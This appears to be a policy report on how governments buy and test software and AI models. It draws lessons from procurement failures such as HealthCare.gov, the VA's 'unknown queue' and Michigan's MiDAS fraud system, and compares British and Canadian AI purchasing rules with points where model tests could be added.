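According to a former reviewer, two assessors that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, said in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from the company. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

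If the reviewer is right, the private warnings helped FedRAMP but not the agencies. An Energy Department official who read only the formal assessment would have seen a recommendation but no sign of the assessors' doubts.

GSA says the system "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet their ethical and contractual duties, and that they should report problems as formal findings. They should, but doing so goes against their commercial interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, which is easier to tolerate when someone else checks their work and penalises bad audits. FedRAMP tried this by putting Kratos on a corrective action plan, under which the firm could have lost its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors extra training.

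Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' answers because it had approved the assessors. That would be reasonable if their official reports were reliable, but FedRAMP had been told privately that the reports were not.

Vendors can also mislead an honest assessor. Prosecutors have accused a former employee of Accenture, a consulting company, of hiding a cloud platform's faults from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

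A frontier model developer that hired its own outside testers would create the same conflict of interest. An agency that receives test results should ask who paid for the testing, what access the testers had, and whether they were free to publish bad results.

### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 to sell health insurance in states that had not set up their own marketplaces. Many people could not use it because of crashes, errors and slow pages.

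The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for HealthCare.gov, had bought the site's two main systems by a fast route. In September 2011 it placed orders under a contract it had awarded to 16 vendors in 2007. Four of them submitted proposals for each system. CMS chose CGI Federal to build the marketplace and QSSI to build a data hub that would check applicants' details against other agencies' records. GAO judged this route reasonable in *Healthcare.Gov* (2014), because the vendors already knew CMS's technology and the agency could start work sooner than it could have with a full competition.

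GAO was more critical of how CMS used that route. CMS placed the marketplace order before it knew how many states would use the site or how many people might enrol. It also agreed to pay the contractors' allowable costs whether or not they finished. This kind of contract needs close supervision, but CMS officials were not sure whether they had received the plan for checking the quality of the contractors' work. Staff found a copy in June 2014, eight months after the launch. *Federal Marketplace*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), also found inadequacies in the planning and procurement.

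The most important check was an operational readiness review, which is meant to confirm that a system is complete and ready to run. CMS scheduled it for March 2013, then moved it to September, just before the launch. CMS held only a partial review, and the contractor was still developing and testing the site afterwards. GAO found that CMS had launched the site without the required verification that it met its performance requirements, but not that CMS had skipped testing altogether.

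The project needed approval from a CMS governance board at each main stage. The board had raised unresolved problems at earlier reviews and had not approved the move to the next stage, but work continued. GAO found no evidence that the board ever gave the required approvals.

The main reason was the deadline. In March 2013 CMS estimated that only 65% of the marketplace system and 75% of the hub would be ready by September. In August it was prepared to take action that could have cost CGI Federal some of its fee, but decided to keep working with the company to meet the date. The law required marketplaces to operate by 1 January 2014, but the health department had chosen 1 October 2013 to give people time to compare plans. It therefore had some room to delay, although each week of delay would have left people less time to enrol.

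CMS's commitments for the marketplace system rose from $56 million to more than $209 million, and for the hub from $30 million to nearly $85 million. In January 2014 CMS gave Accenture a $91 million contract to continue the work, and by June its cost had passed $175 million. CMS withheld only about $267,000, or 2%, of CGI Federal's fees. Better testing would not have saved all this money, because GAO traced most of the growth to new and changing requirements.

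CMS placed the two original orders under the same contract in the same month. Before ordering the hub, it had built a prototype and could give the contractor a clear technical framework. It could not do this for the marketplace. Costs for both grew at a similar rate in the first year, but the hub's grew less in the second. The comparison is imperfect because the hub was also a simpler system, but it suggests that what CMS knew before ordering mattered more than the purchasing method.

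### The Veterans Affairs health record system

In May 2018 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) awarded the health technology company Cerner a ten-year contract for a new electronic health record system, without full competition. Audacy's *Problems continue to plague VA electronic health record rollout, IG says* put the contract's value at $16 billion. Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022) put the wider programme's cost above $21 billion.

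VA first launched the system on 24 October 2020, at the Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Washington state. Doctors who ordered a scan or an appointment chose a destination from a menu, but the software could not match some of the listed destinations to certain orders. It sent those orders to a holding area called the "unknown queue". The doctor received no warning, and the order looked complete. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), by VA's inspector general, found that the software had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders by June 2021.

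A fairly simple test could have exposed the fault before the launch. Staff could have placed sample orders for each destination on the menu and checked that they arrived. They could also have entered the same orders in the old system, which rejected invalid orders and warned doctors about them.

Staff may not have known they needed such a test. Every version of Cerner's product has an option to activate the queue, but the inspector general found no evidence that Cerner gave VA usable information about it before the launch. VA's deputy secretary replied that Cerner and VA had discussed and developed the queue together. The inspector general rejected this claim, but if it was true, VA had even less excuse for not testing the queue.

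VA's senior leaders and its modernisation office could delay the launch and, later, pause the rollout. A staff member reported lost orders four days after the launch. According to VA OIG (2022), the deputy secretary received information about harm to patients in November 2021 and passed details about the queue to the head of the modernisation office the next month. A later VA OIG report on pharmacy problems indicates that VA still launched the system at another site around the end of April 2022.

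The people making these decisions did not always have or give accurate information. That April the head of the modernisation office told Congress there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patients. In June the same official told the inspector general that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspector general's staff had found 522 that morning. In separate work on training for the system, the inspector general's office criticised programme leaders for a lack of care and due diligence.

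Clinical reviewers from VA's own health service made 1,286 assessments and found 149 cases of harm:

- 2 major
- 52 moderate
- 95 minor

One of the major cases involved a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The software sent an order for his follow-up psychiatric care to the queue, so nobody scheduled it. He later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand, and a hospital admitted him. Between the launch and May 2022, the health service counted 1,134 patient safety events in total.

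The deputy secretary argued that human error mainly caused the unfilled orders, and that the count wrongly included radiology orders, which made up about 77% of the total. The inspector general replied that staff had to deal with each of those orders to make sure the patient got the right care. This dispute affects the count of 11,000 orders much more than the 149 cases of harm, which reviewers identified by examining what happened to patients.

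A thorough trial at the hospital before launch would probably have helped more than a full competition. A competition might have led VA to ask several vendors what their software did with an order it could not deliver. But the fault depended partly on how VA's clinics and services were set up in the menu, and nobody could have tested that until after VA awarded the contract.

### Michigan's MiDAS

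The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) processed unemployment claims and looked for fraud. Michigan bought it through an ordinary competition, and nearly four years passed between hiring a consultant to manage the project and opening the system to claimants. The state hired the consulting company, CSG, in January 2010. CSG helped with the request for proposals, vendor selection and contract negotiations, according to the Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget's *Change Notice No. 11 to Contract No. 071B0200123* (2014). In August 2011 the state signed a contract with FAST Enterprises to adapt its off-the-shelf software. MiDAS opened to claimants in October 2013, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

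The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* explains how the system decided that someone had committed fraud:

1. MiDAS compared a claimant's records with wages reported by employers.
2. If the records disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said they had not meant to mislead anyone.
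4. It demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant did not pay or appeal, it began taking their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

The state paid for testing of MiDAS, its unemployment software. A contract change in January 2012 added a test manager, and a work plan from November 2013, just after the launch, made CSG responsible for overseeing user acceptance testing. In such testing, future users check that a system does what the buyer asked for. MiDAS could have passed, because the unemployment agency had written the rules itself and asked for software that treated a failure to respond as fraud. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, later testified that, apart from the odd hiccup, "it did what we thought it was to do".

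To find out whether its rules were right, the agency could have run MiDAS on several hundred old cases that experienced investigators had already decided, and compared the answers. This would have been a use-case evaluation, much like the benefits office giving its chatbot 1,000 old claims. It might also have revealed a second fault. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records that the Detroit Free Press obtained point to a major problem with importing data, so MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information.

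The agency's director could have stopped or changed the system, and at least two advisers had suggested changes. CSG recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, said he had advised against the fraud rules but that his advice "went unheeded". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* says it is unclear whether he warned Moffet-Massey, her predecessor or both.

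Money probably influenced the agency. Michigan's auditor had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Even CSG urged it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that while the agency was introducing the system, under a contract worth more than $47 million, it laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. They would have been the most likely to notice that the results were wrong.

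MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate shouldn't be applied to all 53,633, because it came from cases that the computer had decided, according to the Associated Press (2017). In 2017 the agency was working through about 28,000 cases from the same period and had reversed about 47.5% of those it reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff may have had a larger part in deciding those cases, but accusations that are reversed almost half the time are still very poor evidence of fraud.

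Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) derives a 92% error rate from a state audit, which found that judges upheld only 8% of fraud findings on appeal. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all fraud findings could be lower. The appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, but it had started growing before MiDAS launched, according to FOX 17 (2016).

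Some claimants lost their homes after being accused. The agency charged one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $34,475, of which $28,380 was a penalty. It took nearly $6,000 from the tax refunds and wages of another, Kristen Mendyk, who accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. MiDAS could not distinguish mistakes from deliberate misreporting.

Human involvement did not always help. Agency staff decided some cases themselves but used the same rules as the software, so an examiner who had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud would reach the same wrong result. Federal agencies that exempt an AI tool from testing because a person makes the final decision should check that the person is free to disagree with the tool.

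The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told Moffet-Massey that the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Labor Department concluded that such decisions broke federal rules, though the agency had argued that they did not. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. It kept using MiDAS, however, and during the pandemic the system found fraud too rarely. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that the software could not handle some kinds of suspected fraud in emergency claims.

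### Whether speed was to blame

| Purchase | Route | What officials did not know | Who could have stopped it | Why it went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC High | One agency's approval, on which others relied | How Microsoft protected data between servers | Justice Department, then FedRAMP | Agencies already used it |
| HealthCare.gov | Orders under an existing contract | Whether the site met its performance requirements | CMS and its governance board | The October deadline |
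| Veterans' health records | Award without full competition | That the software could lose orders | VA's leaders | They apparently did not know about the queue before the first launch |
| MiDAS | Ordinary competition | How often its fraud findings were right | The agency's director | Probably pressure to find more fraud |

The fast route did the most damage with GCC High. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards, so one weak review affected many buyers. The mistake was to let agencies use the product during FedRAMP's own review, which was extremely slow. If FedRAMP had refused GCC High within three months, far fewer agencies would have had to change their plans.

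The HealthCare.gov order did not remove any test, because CMS's rules required the readiness review and the board's approval no matter how the agency bought the system. VA's award gave the department fewer chances to question vendors, but an ordinary competition for commercial software would not have required it to check for lost orders either. So none of the three federal routes clearly skipped a test that the ordinary route would have required.

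MiDAS is strong evidence that a slow, competitive purchase is not enough to prevent this kind of failure. It does not show that fast purchasing is harmless, since Michigan might have done even worse if it had chosen a vendor in a month.

Weak testing duties explain more of these failures. Michigan tested whether the software followed its rules, but apparently had no duty to find out whether the rules identified fraud. Even when testing is required, it protects people only if someone has both the power and a reason to act on a bad result. CMS had a sensible testing duty and launched anyway. FedRAMP had capable reviewers, but could not make the Justice Department stop using a product that the department had approved itself.

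The deadline was decisive only for HealthCare.gov. The Defense Department's 30-day target for deploying new models could have a similar effect.

Dependence on a product already in use decided the outcome for GCC High and may also have kept VA's rollout going. In a later article on lessons for AI, ProPublica compared OneGov's discounts with an earlier Microsoft offer of free security upgrades to government customers. Once agencies had installed the upgrades, they had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees, because switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly. Microsoft says it only aimed to respond to an urgent government request for security help.

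Chatbots may be easier to replace than an email system, since several companies sell similar ones and staff can type the same question into another. But a model gets harder to replace once an agency has connected it to its records and built its daily work around it, so the best time to test is before then.

### How much of this applies to AI models

These cases are more useful for understanding how officials handle tests than for deciding what to test in a model. GCC High showed how hard it is to refuse a product that is already widely used, which applies fairly directly to AI. But its missing encryption diagrams don't help anyone decide how to test a model's behavior.

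Conventional software is also easier to inspect than a frontier model. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and anyone who read its rules could have seen that an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. An agency can't learn how a frontier model will treat a claimant who doesn't reply by reading its weights. It has to run the model and study its answers, which makes testing more important than it was for MiDAS.

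HealthCare.gov failed publicly on its first day, so CMS could start repairs at once. A chatbot that leaves appeal deadlines out of its summaries would be more like VA's unknown queue. The summary would look finished, just as the doctor's order did, and the office might learn of the problem only after claimants had missed their deadlines.

AI models are easier to test in one respect, because an agency can try a hosted chatbot on old cases within days, before it signs a large contract or connects the model to anything. CMS could not test the whole HealthCare.gov site until its contractors had built most of it. Officials who buy a chatbot therefore have less excuse for leaving the trial until the last month.

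MiDAS and the veterans' system each failed at a particular task, which is a reason to run use-case evaluations. None of the four cases involved dangerous capabilities or resistance to misuse, so they give no direct evidence about how often a missing model-level evaluation leads to harm, or how much harm such an evaluation would prevent.

These four cases can't show how often fast purchasing fails. Auditors and reporters examined them because something had gone wrong, so the sample leaves out purchases that worked. Three of the four involved a shortcut, but that proportion means little unless we know how common shortcuts are. If nine in ten government software purchases used one, at least three of any four failures would usually involve a shortcut, even if shortcuts had no effect on the risk. To estimate the effect of speed, a researcher would need a sample of fast and slow purchases chosen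 before anyone knew how they had turned out, and would have to look for failures that received little publicity as well as the well-known ones.

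## How British and Canadian purchasing frameworks check AI

Britain and Canada also let public bodies buy AI from suppliers that a central agency has approved in advance. Canada does much more than Britain to check how departments use the software. But neither country requires departments to test a frontier model's behaviour, or obtain someone else's test results, before buying it.

### How suppliers join G-Cloud

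G-Cloud, the British government's catalogue of cloud services, is the closest equivalent of GSA's Schedule. Public bodies spent £2.9 billion through it in the 2024/25 financial year, according to Berry in Local Government Lawyer. The Find a Tender notice for the latest version, G-Cloud 15, gives an estimated value of £14 billion over four years from September 2026. The Government Commercial Agency, which absorbed the Crown Commercial Service in April 2026, is responsible for G-Cloud.

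A supplier must enter its company details, complete a declaration and describe at least one service before it can begin the financial assessment (Crown Commercial Service, 2025). It also needs a Technical Ability Certificate, which is meant to show that it can do the work, and must pass assessments of quality, price and social value, according to Crown Commercial Service's *Supplier Session for GC15 October 2025* (2025).

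Officials verify only some of this. They assess the supplier's finances, and Stotles' *From 14 to 15 the G-Cloud supplier playbook* reports that they now check all certificates before a supplier appears in the catalogue. But the supplier writes its own description of what the product does. Stotles lists Cyber Essentials Plus, a security certificate that requires an outside technical audit, as mandatory in only two of the five lots (categories of service). A chatbot would probably belong in one of the software lots, where the certificate is optional.

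None of these steps involves trying the product. The Crown Commercial Service designed the process for large numbers of suppliers, so officials could hardly try every service. Buyers can order in any lot without holding a competition, and contracts can last up to 60 months, according to Public Sector Executive. A British benefits office could choose a chatbot from the catalogue in late 2026 and still be paying for it in 2031, by which time the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times.

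### Britain's purchasing system for AI

Britain also has a supplier list specifically for AI, called RM6200. The Crown Commercial Service (2023) valued it at £400 million. According to the Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it now runs until February 2029.

A company can ask to join the supplier list at any time and is added once it meets the selection criteria and accepts the terms, as a Crown Commercial Service diagram shows. A buyer filters the list by its needs, such as the type of AI, and invites the matching suppliers to compete. The buyer has to use the filtered list within two working days, because new suppliers may join after that. This rule keeps the competition fair to suppliers, but no similar rule covers a model that has changed since its supplier joined.

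The compulsory competition makes this better suited to testing than G-Cloud. A buyer could announce that it will try disguised requests for dangerous help on each bidder's chatbot and score the refusals, but the standard documents leave that to the buyer. Crown Commercial Service's *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers* offers screening questions that "could be added to an invitation to tender" if the purchase has an ethical dimension. Suppliers answer them in their own words. The document asks for openness about how the supplier built the service, and also covers bias and whether the supplier can explain the results.

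The Government Commercial Agency also provides a standard contract schedule on "implementation plan and testing". A benefits office could use it to require a use-case evaluation after the award, such as a trial on old claims. The agency says the purchasing system complies with the government's AI procurement guidelines, but this offers limited reassurance. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) came out more than two years before ChatGPT and was almost certainly not written with today's chatbots in mind.

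It is hard to tell how often buyers ask the ethics questions, because they are optional and the agency gives no count.

### The AI Security Institute's role in purchasing

Expert testers at the British government's AI Security Institute examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, sometimes before release. Neither buying route includes this kind of model-level evaluation.

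The institute appears to have no formal role in either route. The Government Commercial Agency lists more than 50 documents for the AI purchasing system, and none of their titles mentions the institute or dangerous-capability testing. The assessments that the Crown Commercial Service described to G-Cloud bidders don't include a test by the institute either.

The government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Both provide for cooperation with the institute, but they are not legally binding, and neither requires testing before the company can sell to the government.

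British buyers, much like American buyers with CAISI, therefore can't count on the version on sale having been tested, or on seeing the results of any test.

### Canada's list of AI suppliers

Canada's purchasing department published its AI source list in January 2019. It received 87 responses and approved 74 suppliers in the first round, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list*. The Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* now has roughly 245 entries in three bands. Companies in the lowest band can win contracts worth up to C$1 million, and those in the highest up to C$37.5 million.

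To qualify for Canada's AI source list, a company must have delivered AI projects within the previous three years and give at least one reference for each. The top band requires five projects. CanadaBuys' *AI-IA Artificial Intelligence Source List* reproduces answers to suppliers from 2020, in which officials refused to count unfinished projects or to treat four milestones of one project as four projects. Companies must also disclose relevant foreign criminal charges and convictions. According to the OECD, they must also demonstrate competence in AI ethics, which GSA does not ask for when it reviews a Schedule offer.

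These are sensible checks on a company, but the company could pass them all without anyone in government having tried its model. Listed suppliers still have to compete for each contract, according to CanadaBuys' *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List*, and a department could test their products at that point.

Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the Canadian developer Cohere are on the list, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. A department that wanted to buy Anthropic's Claude through the list would probably have to use a listed cloud company or consultancy, so the entry checks would not have covered Anthropic.

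The list also shows which suppliers have promised to ask their government customers for the results of Canada's impact questionnaire. Fewer than three in ten have made the promise, including Microsoft and Amazon but not Google Cloud or Cohere. The promise isn't binding and doesn't help a company win contracts, so the low figure is weak evidence about how responsibly these companies behave.

### When Canada's rules cover a chatbot

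Canada's main safeguard, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, applies to the department using the AI. The department must assess any automated system it uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they receive a benefit.

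The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples that settle most questions about chatbots.

| What the chatbot does | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Helps staff brainstorm or draft documents | No |
| Directs people to government websites | No |
| Summarises a claimant's information for the officer deciding eligibility | Yes |
| Recommends a course of action to an officer | Yes |
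| Runs on sample data in a test environment | No |
| Takes part in a pilot that affects decisions about real people | Yes |

A general chatbot for office work is therefore outside the directive, as it is outside OMB's rules for high-impact AI. Security and privacy rules still apply, and the guide suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily.

For decisions about people, Canada's directive is much broader than OMB's "principal basis" test. The directive applies if the AI contributes at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision, so a manager could not avoid testing by saying that the chatbot only sorts claims. It also covers pilots involving real claimants, which OMB lets agencies exempt.

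However, the directive binds only about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own law, which is a large gap because a tax agency makes decisions about so many people. The directive also does not cover the armed forces or national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to follow as much of it as they can for those systems.

### Scoring a claims chatbot

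Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department whose system is covered answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (measures to reduce the risk). The tool uses the answers to assign the system one of four impact levels.

Suppose a Canadian benefits office wants a chatbot to read new claims and recommend to an officer whether to approve or deny them. These are the maximum scores in each area, alongside invented scores for the office.

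| Area of risk | Maximum | The office's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 98 |

The office scores 98 out of 169, or 58%, which puts the chatbot at Level III. But the office can deduct 15% from its risk score if its answers about mitigation earn at least 80% of the 77 points available. With 62 mitigation points, the minimum needed, the score falls to 83.3, or 49%, and the chatbot drops to Level II.

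The requirements increase with the level. The table below follows the directive's April 2023 text. The Secretariat has since amended the directive, but its 2026 guidance still links peer review and human involvement to the level.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Who can make the final decision | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | The system | No special approval |
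| II | 26% to 50% | At least one expert | The system | No special approval |
| III | 51% to 75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's top official |
| IV | 76% to 100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

With one more mitigation point, the office could avoid having to get its top official's approval or leave the final decision to a person. Rewarding departments for taking precautions is reasonable, but a cut-off this sharp gives an office near the line a strong reason to be generous with its answers.

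The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is a poor rule for frontier models, because a buyer often doesn't know how the vendor trained the model or whether it will keep changing. An office that knows less about its chatbot could therefore get a lower score on the risk questions.

The questionnaire also gives the model little weight, since questions about the algorithm can contribute only 15 of the 169 points. The project section covers the risk of someone exploiting the system, but an official can answer that part without trying to exploit it.

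### Testing and review before launch

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the result matches the system it built. It then publishes the final version. These deadlines are tied to the project's stages rather than the purchase, so a department could sign a contract before completing the questionnaire a second time. However, it must consult its lawyers before buying the system, including about licence terms that might prevent testing.

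Before launch, the department must also have processes for testing the data and the underlying model for unintended bias and other causes of unfair results. This requirement applies at every level, including Level I, and is the closest either country's rules come to requiring a model test. But its purpose is to protect the people affected by the decisions, so it is mainly a use-case evaluation. The office could comply by checking whether the chatbot rejects more valid claims in French than in English, without testing whether it helps people make weapons.

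From Level II upwards, the department must consult outside experts and publish their review or a plain-language summary before launch. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the reviewers assess the questionnaire and supporting documents, which they could do without using the chatbot. The department may also hire a contractor as the reviewer. The contractor then faces a milder version of the conflict that FedRAMP's assessors face, because its client wants the project to go ahead. Even so, this arrangement is more independent than OMB's, in which the reviewer works for the same agency.

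The directive's rules on access suit older software better than hosted models. A department must obtain and keep every released version of any proprietary component. OpenAI is unlikely to hand over the weights of each new model, so a department using ChatGPT for decisions would presumably need an exception. The government may also test proprietary systems and bring in outside experts, but only when a specific audit, investigation or legal proceeding makes it necessary. GSA's language model clause is better for testing because it lets an agency test whenever it likes.

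Canada's written rules handle updates well. They treat an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities as a significant change, which requires an updated questionnaire, but exclude ordinary retraining that doesn't much affect those capabilities. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 would probably count as a significant change, but the department would need to know about the replacement to update the questionnaire.

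### Evidence on compliance

There is little evidence on whether departments follow the directive. The Secretariat oversees compliance, but its guidance doesn't include the number of systems that lack the published questionnaire they should have. Publication helps outsiders check compliance, but they first have to know that a system exists.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which its staff wrote for consultation, lists scope, periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges and risks. Timing matters because a questionnaire published after launch is too late for the first claimants.

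Some critics wanted the Secretariat to go beyond enforcing the existing rules. The advocacy group AIGS Canada asked for mandatory safety cases for advanced AI in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), comparing them with safeguards in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A convincing safety case for a frontier model would almost certainly need model-level test results. The Secretariat doesn't ask for a safety case in its May 2026 guidance on the questionnaire.

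### What the United States could borrow

Adopting Canada's broad definition of a covered decision would improve American testing the most. The definition would probably cover many of the tools that US agencies excluded from the high-impact category, because those tools still contribute something to a decision. The drawback would be more paperwork for minor tools, though Canada limits this by requiring less of systems at Level I.

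American agencies could also adopt Canada's outside review and publish the findings before launch. A published review would have let outsiders see the dispute over the Small Business Administration's fraud model earlier.

FedRAMP leaves a gap when a provider adds a new model, and Canada's rule on upgrades would help fill it. Canada's guide is clearer than OMB's memo that a capability upgrade calls for a new assessment. American agencies would still need advance notice from the vendor, which the Canadian directive does not secure for hosted models.

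Britain has less to offer, but its template of questions for bidders would be easy to copy. GSA could write similar questions for agencies ordering chatbots, covering who tested the exact version on sale, for which dangerous capabilities, and with what results. But if the questions were optional, as Britain's are, an officer in a hurry could leave them out.

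## Where a model test could be placed

Asking bidders questions, as Britain does, would bring a model test into American purchasing only when an agency places an order. Officials could also test a model before GSA lists it, alongside the FedRAMP review, before staff use it for a particular purpose, or whenever the vendor changes it. Much the same test would work at most of these points, but they differ in who waits for the result and who can reject the model.

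| Point | Likely tester | Legal instrument | Who can refuse the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule listing | GSA's safety team, with help from CAISI | A change to GSA's Schedule terms | GSA's contracting officer |
| Shared evidence file | CAISI or an outside laboratory | OMB guidance, plus the vendor's consent to sharing | Each agency, for itself |
| Agency order | The buying agency | The agency's request for quotations | The agency's contracting officer |
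| Approval of use | The office that wants to use the tool | M-25-21 for high-impact uses, agency policy for others | The official who accepts the risk |
| Model change | Whoever ran the earlier test | Contract terms on notice and old versions | The agency, by suspending the new model |

### What a useful result would contain

A buyer needs to know which version of the model the testers used, with what settings and tools, what they tried, how often the model failed, and who paid them. The number of attempts also matters. If testers send a chatbot 300 disguised requests for help with a nerve agent and it refuses them all, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model that fails once in 100 attempts has roughly a 5% chance of refusing all 300. With 3,000 attempts and no failures, that figure would fall to about 0.1%. Both figures assume that the requests resemble those a real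 attacker would try, which nobody can guarantee.

Outside testers often have little time. Those who get access before a model's release may have from less than a week to more than 20 business days, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

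Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers deeper access the more a model has changed. For a minor update, testers might only send questions and read the answers (black-box access). After a big jump in capability, they would also get a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. For the largest jumps, they might get full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

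A federal agency that buys a hosted chatbot mostly has black-box access to the finished product. Charnock and colleagues warn that a product's guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits can leave testers with too few answers for a reliable result. But the agency is buying the guardrails too, so a test with them on is the right way to judge what an ordinary employee could get out of the chatbot.

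No federal purchasing rule sets the length or price of such a test. Assuming a short test takes two weeks and a long one takes six, with six testers who each cost $6,000 a week including overheads, the short test would cost $72,000 and the long one $216,000, before computing bills.

### Before GSA lists the product

GSA could refuse to list a model until GSA's safety team had tested it. One test would then serve every agency that buys through the Schedule, and the vendor would have to wait two to six weeks only once. GSA did something similar when it tested Grok before announcing the 42-cent deal.

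GSA also has a fairly quick way to change its terms. According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), GSA released its March AI clause through the comment process for a Schedule update instead of traditional rulemaking. GSA still took almost seven months to finalize the wording. Demanding a developer's unpublished test results could conflict with the FAR's general protection for software vendors' technical information. GSA could avoid that dispute by testing the hosted product itself.

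A test at the listing stage would most likely fail because its results would go out of date. GSA lists brands, so a good result for one version of ChatGPT would carry over to later versions that nobody had tested. Listing each version separately would solve this, but a contracting officer would have to modify the contract for every release.

Vendors might also sell to agencies through government-wide contracts other than the Schedule. GSA meant the June draft of its language model clause to cover several of these as well as the Schedule, according to Alston & Bird. A listing test would need to cover the same contracts, or a vendor that failed it could sell through one of the others.

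### Beside the security review

CAISI or an outside laboratory could test a model while FedRAMP reviews the service that hosts it, and agencies could read the two sets of results together. FedRAMP's assessors would assess only security. The results would need a public summary and a restricted section for details that could help an attacker.

Sharing test results between agencies probably needs no new law. OMB already tells agencies to reuse each other's AI assessments, but the contract terms it requires protect sharing only within an agency. Either OMB would have to widen those terms or the vendor would have to let other agencies see the results. One tester would bear the cost for each version, so agencies would pay much less than if each ran its own test.

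Each agency would read the file and decide for itself whether to use the model, as agencies are supposed to do with FedRAMP's security packages. No central body would have the power to refuse a model.

Officials might stop reading the file and treat its existence as approval. A weak test could then spread through government, as the Justice Department's approval of GCC High did. A plain statement at the top, such as "the testers did not examine help with cyberattacks", would make the file harder to mistake for approval. The file could also become outdated if no one had the job of updating it.

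### In the agency's order

A contracting officer can already ask for test evidence in a request for quotations. The benefits office could ask for results that are less than 90 days old, cover the exact version on offer, and come from testers who are free to publish bad results. If a model did badly, the officer would buy a different one.

Reading existing results might add a day or two to the purchase, while a new test would add two weeks or more. The office would also pay the whole cost, which is hard to justify for a $1 order.

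The low price is also the most likely reason for failure, because an officer can place such a small order without requesting quotations. GSA could help by putting test results in the catalogue entry, where even an officer in a hurry would see them.

### When an agency approves a use

OMB already requires agencies to test high-impact AI on their own tasks before deployment. The benefits office could run its 1,000 old claims through the chatbot in a few days. Caseworkers would carry on as before, and only the proposed new use would have to wait. The official responsible for accepting the risk could refuse the new use without affecting the staff who use the same chatbot for emails.

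An agency could add a model-level evaluation here by changing its own policy. It would be sensible to base the requirement on which systems and data the model can access. The office would have to obtain test results on hidden instructions, cheating and resistance to misuse before connecting a chatbot to staff mailboxes or the claims database. It could skip this step for a chatbot that only drafts text in a separate window.

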